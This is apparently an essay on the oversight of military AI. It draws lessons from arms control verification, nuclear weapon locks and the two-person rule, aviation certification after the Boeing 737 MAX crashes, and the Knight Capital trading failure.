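Members of the US defence committees can read classified material and question officials in closed hearings, but they need to know what to ask for. During the air campaign against Iran, committee leaders did not know how the military was using AI in its strikes. Public inventories of AI uses offer limited help. GAO noted in 2025 that the Defense Department is exempt from the requirement for other federal agencies to submit them. The Pentagon's own first inventory also left out classified activities, according to GAO.

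Secrecy also affects internal checks. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, Bot Mutiny reported. Analysts handle the most sensitive intelligence on those networks, where mistakes could matter most.

Courts have more difficulty than legislatures because a plaintiff must prove an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. People whose location data was searched by a military model would face the same obstacle, because the government keeps records of such searches secret.

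Even a plaintiff with an obvious injury may be denied the evidence. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report became public around 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment but described maintenance failures that would have helped the widows, which a judge might have noticed by reading it in private.

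Britain allows something closer to that. Under a 2013 law, a civil court can examine secret evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared "special advocate" argues for the excluded party. After seeing the evidence, the advocate can hardly discuss it with that party, and so may never learn that a witness lied about a date or a place. The evidence still gets more scrutiny than the report in *Reynolds* did.

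Courts can also refuse to review a military strike for reasons other than secrecy. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the family of two men killed by an American drone strike in Yemen asked a court to declare the strike unlawful. The federal appeals court in Washington held that judges may not second-guess such a decision by the executive, whatever the evidence. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result, but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke" and that somebody had to hold the executive to account.

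## How arms control treaties have been verified

A legislature can summon only its own country's defence officials, so states that want to check each other's weapons have to agree in advance what each side will declare, who may visit and what the visitors may see. These agreements have had very different results.

| Regime | What was counted | Who looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF and START treaties | Missiles, launchers and warheads | Inspectors from the other side, plus satellites | Both sides destroyed the missiles they had promised to; Russia later broke the INF Treaty |
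| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium and plutonium | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991; caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons stocks and certain industrial chemicals | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks; Syria still used chemical weapons |
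| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nobody | Defectors and a leak exposed a huge Soviet programme |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | Mines and minefields that governments report | Campaigners and other governments | Members destroyed tens of millions of mines; five members have since left |

### Missiles that both sides could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to a State Department statement published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012). Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited the bases to check the list, watched crews destroy the missiles and returned to confirm that closed bases had not reopened.

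A factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, was harder to monitor because it had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and which had a very similar first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and could watch its gates day and night for up to 13 years, but could not go inside. They weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20 and took an image of the missile through its canister. They were looking for a 20-centimetre difference in the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors had a matching post outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

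The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range nuclear weapons. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a missile actually carried. This made counting easy but inflated the totals. In July 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 warheads under START's rules, although the Pentagon put the number actually deployed below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. START also required both sides to share telemetry, the technical readings a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Each side could use the other's telemetry to work out what a new missile could do.

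The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting those actually on each missile. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads to hide their shape, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. By early 2020, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

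Critics thought these checks were too weak. Heritage Foundation's *New START* objected that the treaty had dropped permanent monitoring at the factory gates and reduced the exchange of telemetry to a "symbolic gesture". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the 18 inspections accomplished as much as START's 28, because each of the ten base inspections did work that used to take two. That is a good answer for declared missiles, but the critics also worried about missiles Russia might never declare. The treaty addressed those less directly, by requiring Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk so that American satellites could look for it. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2019 that Russia also had a complaint, that it could not verify that launchers the United States had converted to non-nuclear use would stay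 converted.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows the effect of losing both. American officials had "high confidence" that Russia carried out no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Officials can use satellites to count silos and submarines, but cannot easily see how many warheads are on a missile. The department added that inspections would have reduced the uncertainty but not eliminated it.

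New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russian officials promised to keep to its main limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for arms control talks. In December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

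Inspectors are unlikely to return soon, so the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points to a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which states would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and bombers. This could replace some of the old checks but would have the same trouble with warheads.

### What a random sample can catch

Inspectors rarely visit every site, so much depends on how likely a sample is to include a violation. Suppose a country has declared 100 sites, five of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 18 chosen at random. They miss the violation only if all five bad sites are among the 82 they do not visit. The chance of that is

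(82/100) × (81/99) × (80/98) × (79/97) × (78/96) ≈ 0.36

so the chance of finding at least one bad site is about 64%. It varies a great deal with the scale of the cheating.

| Sites in violation, out of 100 | Chance that 18 random visits find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 20 | 99% |

Whether this is good enough depends on which violations the verifier wants to catch. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes two American standards. In the 1970s, officials wanted "adequate" verification, which covered only militarily significant violations, as UNIDIR and VERTIC's test does. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller breaches that called for a political response. A sample of 18 does well by the older standard if only widespread cheating would matter militarily, but it would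 usually miss cheating at a single site.

If the five sites keep cheating and the inspectors draw a new sample the next year, the chance of catching at least one over the two years rises to 87%. Reaching 95% in a single year would take 45 visits.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If they do so only half the time, their chance of detecting a violation in the first year falls from 64% to 38%. If the country is cheating at an undeclared 101st site, no number of random visits to the 100 declared sites will reveal it.

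### Nuclear material, declared and hidden

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make weapons. The checks, known as safeguards, resemble a stocktake. Inspectors start with the amount of material a plant held at the beginning of the year, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there now. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

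At a large plant, measurement errors can add up to enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA puts the amount needed for a first bomb at roughly 8 kilograms. If a plant handles 800 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, its records can be off by 8 kilograms even if nothing has been stolen.

Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq mostly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, in the places where it had declared it, and found the records in reasonable order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium elsewhere, including in other buildings on a site that inspectors regularly visited. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq also hid the extent of the programme from American intelligence and came very close to getting a bomb. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them much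 wider powers.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states can sign on top of their ordinary safeguards agreements. States that sign must declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cotton swabs. A laboratory can find microscopic particles of uranium on a swab and tell whether the uranium has been enriched, which makes it much harder to hide enrichment by cleaning up before a visit. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran, for example, stopped applying it in 2021.

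Inspectors can detect a violation without being able to stop it, as happened in North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples of North Korea's plutonium and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to see two suspicious sites. North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 tested a nuclear weapon.

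### Chemicals with peaceful uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that suit that purpose. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks, for example, but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The treaty uses this general-purpose criterion because simply banning a list of substances would not work, since many poisons have ordinary uses and chemists keep inventing new ones.

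A rule about purpose is hard to inspect, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare. One includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks. Members report each year on past and planned work with the listed chemicals, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. Inspectors then visit some of the plants. Chlorine is not on any of the lists. The Novichok nerve agents were not listed either when assassins used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although the general-purpose criterion already banned them as weapons.

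The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system has worked very well for declared weapons. By 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

The convention allows **challenge inspections** to look for undeclared weapons. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No state has ever requested one, even though the United States has accused Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria of failing to keep their commitments (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned about the site, might find nothing there, and could face a challenge in return.

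Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

### Two bans without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right under the treaty to visit the city and check. Defectors described the programme a decade later, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

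The ban on biological weapons might have been hard to verify even with inspections, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and a state can destroy its stocks and regrow them from a small sample. Negotiators spent years on a protocol for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

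The convention still has some force. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that no state now admits to having or wanting biological weapons. But the Washington Times (2025) reported American concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran. Without inspections, it is difficult for those states to disprove such suspicions or for anyone else to confirm them.

The Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, also has no permanent inspection body. Members report each year on the mines they hold, those they have destroyed and the areas they still have to clear. Campaigners publish a yearly survey, the *Landmine Monitor*, which compares those reports with evidence from the field. Laying mines is hard to keep secret because they kill and injure people who step on them. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and even some countries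 outside the treaty have cut back on mines.

The stigma against landmines has limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. They gave the required six months' notice rather than staying in and hiding mines. This suggests the treaty can influence law-abiding states while they are members, but may not keep them in when they feel endangered.

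A ban needs less verification when a country would gain little by secretly cheating. A few thousand hidden landmines would not change the balance of power, but a secret biological weapon might, so the lack of inspections is a much bigger weakness in the Biological Weapons Convention than in the landmine ban.

### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Inspectors sometimes need to check an object that its owner cannot let them examine. For example, if a future treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would want to know that the object being dismantled was a real warhead. Detailed radiation measurements could confirm this, but they would also reveal the warhead's design.

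An **information barrier** is a device that makes the measurement and shows only the answer. It consists of a detector and a small computer in a sealed box. The computer might check whether the object contains more than an agreed amount of plutonium, then turn on a green or a red light. The covers that hosts used under New START were a simpler version of the same idea, since inspectors could count the warheads but not see their shape.

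Each side has reason to distrust the box that measures a warhead. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the green light. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart. The others do the measuring, and the box that measured the warhead stays with the host. Britain and Norway built and tested a prototype together, but no such box has yet been used under a treaty to confirm a warhead.

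In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without ever recording its secret design. The method compares a suspect warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile. The host first secretly loads each detector in a row with a starting count. A beam of neutrons then passes through each warhead into the detectors. The starting counts are chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

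| Detector | Secret starting count | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 400 | 900 |
| C | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals, so a row of 1,000s shows that the two warheads match but reveals nothing about how either is built. Real counts would vary a little by chance. A host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake, but the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes with which warhead. The host therefore has a one-in-two chance of going undetected in each round, and about a 3% chance over five rounds.

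### How much inspection a state can tolerate

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because states refuse to accept inspections that would work. An agreement has to give the inspecting side enough transparency to detect cheating without revealing so much that the inspected side becomes easier to attack. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides will not reach a deal.

Part of their argument is a formula for how good the monitoring has to be. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a state will keep to an agreement if

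(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the state loses if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

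Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The expected gain is 5, and monitors need at least a 44% chance of catching the programme. If the weapon is worth 100 instead of 60, they need about 89%. Suppose also that the inspected state can allow enough access for a 60% chance of detection, but any more would show an enemy where to strike. The two sides can then agree to limit the first weapon but not the second.

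The history that Coe and Vaynman examine fits this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a ship that took years to build was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about showing the "bareness of the cupboard".

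In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. Watching the gates of one factory gave it enough transparency at much less risk. The Soviet position also changed, as political leaders concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

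The most troubling case is Iraq, which in the 1990s obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that both hid its weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that in nuclear non-proliferation, verifiers can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. This presumption is useful because states could otherwise hide violations by refusing inspections, but it contributed to a war in Iraq.

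A neutral inspectorate such as the IAEA or the OPCW can reduce the risk that inspections expose a country's secrets by telling other states only whether the country is complying. This works only if the country trusts the inspectors to keep its other secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to trust them.

The trade-off probably does not explain everything. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three cases made up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Domestic politics also matters. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

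### Conditions for success

Verification has worked best where inspectors could count the objects, production was visible, both sides could tolerate the intrusion, and somebody responded to breaches.

Negotiators can sometimes make objects easier to count. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set different limits for bombers that carried nuclear cruise missiles and bombers that did not, so it required differences between the two that satellites could see. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by contrast, failed to define the deployed warheads it limited. Its limit also applied only on 31 December 2012, so, as the Congressional Research Service observes, neither country could violate it before then.

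Production is visible when it is slow and needs large, distinctive factories. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the difficulty of verifying limits on technology with both civilian and military uses depends on how easily an inspector can distinguish those uses and how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. Software tends to have both problems, as does much of biology.

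Responding to breaches has been the hardest condition to meet. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a meeting at which both countries raised complaints and made no progress. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed it to build such missiles but did not remove the Russian ones.

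Sceptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argue that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty and the North Korean case give this view some support. But a state can respond only to breaches it knows about, and without inspections, even flawed ones, it often has to guess. After New START's inspections stopped, American officials could not determine whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

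It is also hard to tell how much compliance was due to verification. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended the lack of checks in the Moscow Treaty by saying that neither side had any interest in breaking it, since both had already planned the cuts. Countries may have kept some of the inspected treaties for the same reason. The INF Treaty is better evidence that inspection mattered. The Votkinsk factory was still making a missile so similar to the banned one that the United States would have had trouble telling which was leaving the factory without inspectors at the gate.

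## Safeguards from nuclear custody, aviation and financial markets

Treaty inspectors mostly find violations after they happen. The people who guard nuclear weapons, certify aircraft and supervise stock markets also use engineering to prevent forbidden acts, and investigators to find out why it failed. To be useful for military AI, a method from these fields has to work even though an enemy is trying to defeat it, most of the evidence is secret, there are few precedents, and the software may change every few weeks.

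### Why nuclear weapons got locks

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. American law required American custody, but in practice this could mean one 18-year-old sentry with a rifle, standing near a German jet loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off. Chet Holifield, chair of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), called it "token custody" at a secret hearing. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, had already proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. The physicist Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, suggested an electronic lock to guard against theft or a "Colonel's Revolt".

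A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that blocks the arming of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. Some early versions took four digits, which allows 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds could find the right one within 28 hours. Later versions take up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Designers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon, so trying to cut around it ruins the weapon.

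In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American units, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that a lock could have any of four aims, each harder to achieve than the last:

- stopping a deranged individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
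- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a war
- making a stolen weapon useless

Wiesner thought the last aim could not be achieved until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock. A ministry that promises a "technical lock" on its drones should likewise specify whom the lock is meant to stop.

### "Always" and "never"

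A US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. A coded lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it can also stop an authorised launch if the code doesn't arrive.

Commanders objected to PALs for that reason. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee in September 1962 that American forces might find their weapons "inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters". He accepted locks for some purposes but was wary of putting them on weapons that only Americans could reach. Holifield agreed with him about weapons on American ships. Wiesner had anticipated the objection and pointed out that headquarters could release the codes to American officers in the field if necessary.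 That would leave the weapons as ready for use as they were without locks, but no better protected.

The Pentagon put off a decision on locks for its Minuteman missiles in August 1963 (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The missiles did get a panel that needed an eight-digit code to enable a launch. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile. Blair's evidence is strong, because the 1973 technical manual has the switches set to eight zeros and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else.

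An inspector who checked only that each launch centre had a code panel would have approved them all. Finding the problem would have required asking a crew to go through the launch procedure without any message from headquarters. An auditor should likewise test a lock on an autonomous weapon by trying to make the weapon fire without authority.

The change in 1977 began because the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crew members. Each would have to go on alert more often, so in return the Air Force decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch. That weakened the **two-person rule**, which requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the two keys in launch centres are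 too far apart for one person to turn both. Blair wrote that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years. A real code, sent only with a launch order, compensated for having only one officer awake.

### Locks and second approvers for military AI

A PAL-style lock could keep an enemy from using a captured drone, or stop a unit from launching an autonomous weapon without permission from headquarters. In American warheads, a switch closes the firing circuit only after receiving a particular pattern of pulses, which signals that a person intends to use the weapon. The warhead cannot store this pattern, so a person has to enter it. Similarly, a drone should not store its own approval.

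Enemy jamming makes the always/never problem worse. Suppose a force sends out 100 drones that each need a code by radio before attacking, and the enemy jams 40 of the links. Those 40 drones fail, so the code requirement has left the enemy an easy way to stop them. If officers enter the codes at launch instead, jamming makes no difference, but nobody controls what the drones attack afterwards. A code that works only in one area and for half an hour would be a reasonable compromise for many missions.

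A PAL controls whether a weapon works, not what it hits. The missiles that struck the school at Minab would presumably have passed such a check, since no one has publicly suggested that their crews fired without authority. A PAL also controls only subordinates. Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, noted that no Cabinet member can curb the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. Likewise, a lock on AI weapons would help a defence ministry control its troops but do little to help a legislature control the ministry, unless someone outside the ministry held one of the keys.

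A second officer's approval can help if the two officers have different information. Suppose each misses 20% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 4%. If they read the same outdated file, the second may miss everything the first missed, leaving the rate at 20%. Two officers looking at one targeting screen therefore satisfy the two-person rule, but the second may catch very few of the first one's mistakes. It would be better to give the second officer recent imagery and hide the software's recommendation from them.

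The nuclear system also separates duties in a way that is easy to copy. The Energy Department's nuclear agency designs the safety and control features, while the Defense Department has custody of the weapons for most of their lives. Sigma 14 access covers secrets about how someone might get around a weapon's controls, and the Defense Department bars people who have it from the two-person teams that can reach a weapon. A similar rule for military AI would bar engineers who can switch off a weapon's limits from operating it. Enemy jamming and software updates would not affect this rule.

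### How aviation grades failures

Aviation regulators first ask what would happen if a part of the aircraft failed. The worse the outcome, the rarer the failure must be and the more evidence the maker must produce. DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level of severity.

| Worst result of a failure | Acceptable rate | Software objectives |
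|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (usually the loss of the aircraft) | About once in a billion flight hours | 71 |
| Hazardous (a few people die or suffer serious injuries) | Once in 10 million | 69 |
| Major (much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries) | Once in 100,000 | 62 |
| Minor | More often | 26 |

Engineers can't prove by flying that a system meets aviation's strictest limit of one failure per billion hours, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. They instead calculate the rate from the design. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

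Grading software by the worst result it could cause would suit military AI well. A target-list generator would go in the top category because one wrong entry can kill more than 100 people. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a review of such software because it isn't a weapon.

The calculations are harder to transfer. They assume that failures happen by chance, but an enemy who learns how to fool one sensor will try to fool both at once. Software tests also transfer poorly to neural networks. At the top level of DO-178C, testers must show that each condition in the program's decisions can affect the result. A neural network could pass this test and still be dangerous, because its code is mostly simple arithmetic and its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability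 in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI weapons, and nobody can calculate how often weapons will encounter such environments in a war.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A grade also depends on who assigns it. The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives this account.

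The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to Boeing, under a programme that Congress requires. Boeing employees checked on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs met the rules. House investigators found that Boeing had not properly classified MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny, Good Morning America reported. Boeing later made MCAS more aggressive without informing the FAA, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of the employees acting for the FAA raised a concern inside the company but did not pass it on to the agency.

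A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other regulators reached similar conclusions. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that Boeing's certification staff had faced "undue pressures", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall System* (2019) notes that the panel did not require consensus, so not every member necessarily agreed with every finding.

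Delegation has an advantage because the maker's engineers know the aircraft best. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported that the FAA defended its record, saying its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs". That is mostly true, but delegation works only if the regulator can understand what the maker sends it. The Pentagon may not meet that condition for AI, given the Air Force's complaint to GAO about suppliers' models and the unfilled posts in the Responsible AI Division.

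Boeing's assumption about pilots is even more relevant. Federal guidelines assumed that a crew would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The international panel recommended relying less on pilots in emergencies and building more protection into the aircraft, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. An armed force that counts on its officers to catch the software's mistakes should measure whether they do, and shouldn't give the software a lower grade just because a person approves its output.

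### Recorders, investigators and near misses

An airliner carries recorders in armoured cases. One stores at least 25 hours of readings, such as speed, height and the position of the controls, and another stores cockpit sound. They record automatically, so investigators do not have to rely on what the crew chose to write down. *Agent Flight Recorder* and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* apply this idea to AI agents. However, a munition's recorder is much less likely to survive than an airliner's.

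Crash investigators are usually independent of the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but does not certify aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising its own work. It can recommend changes but not order them. The FAA (2022) lists recommendations on the Boeing 737 MAX from the NTSB, the international panel and the Indonesian crash investigation. Europe's regulator, EASA, did its own design review before letting the aircraft fly there again, and kept that review separate from the crash investigations (*Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report*, 2021).

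A country could set up a similar board for AI-assisted strikes, with security clearances and a duty to publish what it safely can. Secrecy would slow its investigations but wouldn't make them impossible. A greater difficulty is knowing when to investigate. Everybody notices when an airliner crashes, but a force that bombs the wrong building may record the strike as a success. The board would therefore need the power to open cases based on reports by journalists, aid groups and foreign governments.

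Aviation also learns from nonfatal incidents when people report them. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault. An extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the part MCAS was moving, and the plane landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

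NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and people who report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. For military AI, the equivalent report would come from an officer who cancels a strike because the software has mislabelled a building. Other units need that information the same day, and officers would probably need similar protection from penalties. Even very secretive organisations can collect such reports. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, from mechanical failures to deliberate breaches of safety rules.

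Reports of near misses would also give armed forces more comparable events to learn from. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, many in identical aircraft, yet regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. Wars are rarer and differ more from one another, so a force that waited for several similar disasters would learn too slowly.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

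Stock markets resemble AI-assisted warfare in their speed. Since 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. These **pre-trade limits** must block orders that look like mistakes or would take the firm past a set amount of money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened to a large broker without adequate limits.

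In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had old code, unused since 2003, for splitting a customer's order into smaller ones. Knight had since moved the function that controlled when this code stopped, and had never retested the code. The new software also reused the setting that had once switched the old code on.

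When the market opened on 1 August, the old code began sending orders and could not stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too. Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

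Knight had a limit that could have prevented most of the loss. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million cap, but the cap was not connected to any system that could stop an order. The firm relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion, so an automatic cap would have stopped the trading within about a second.

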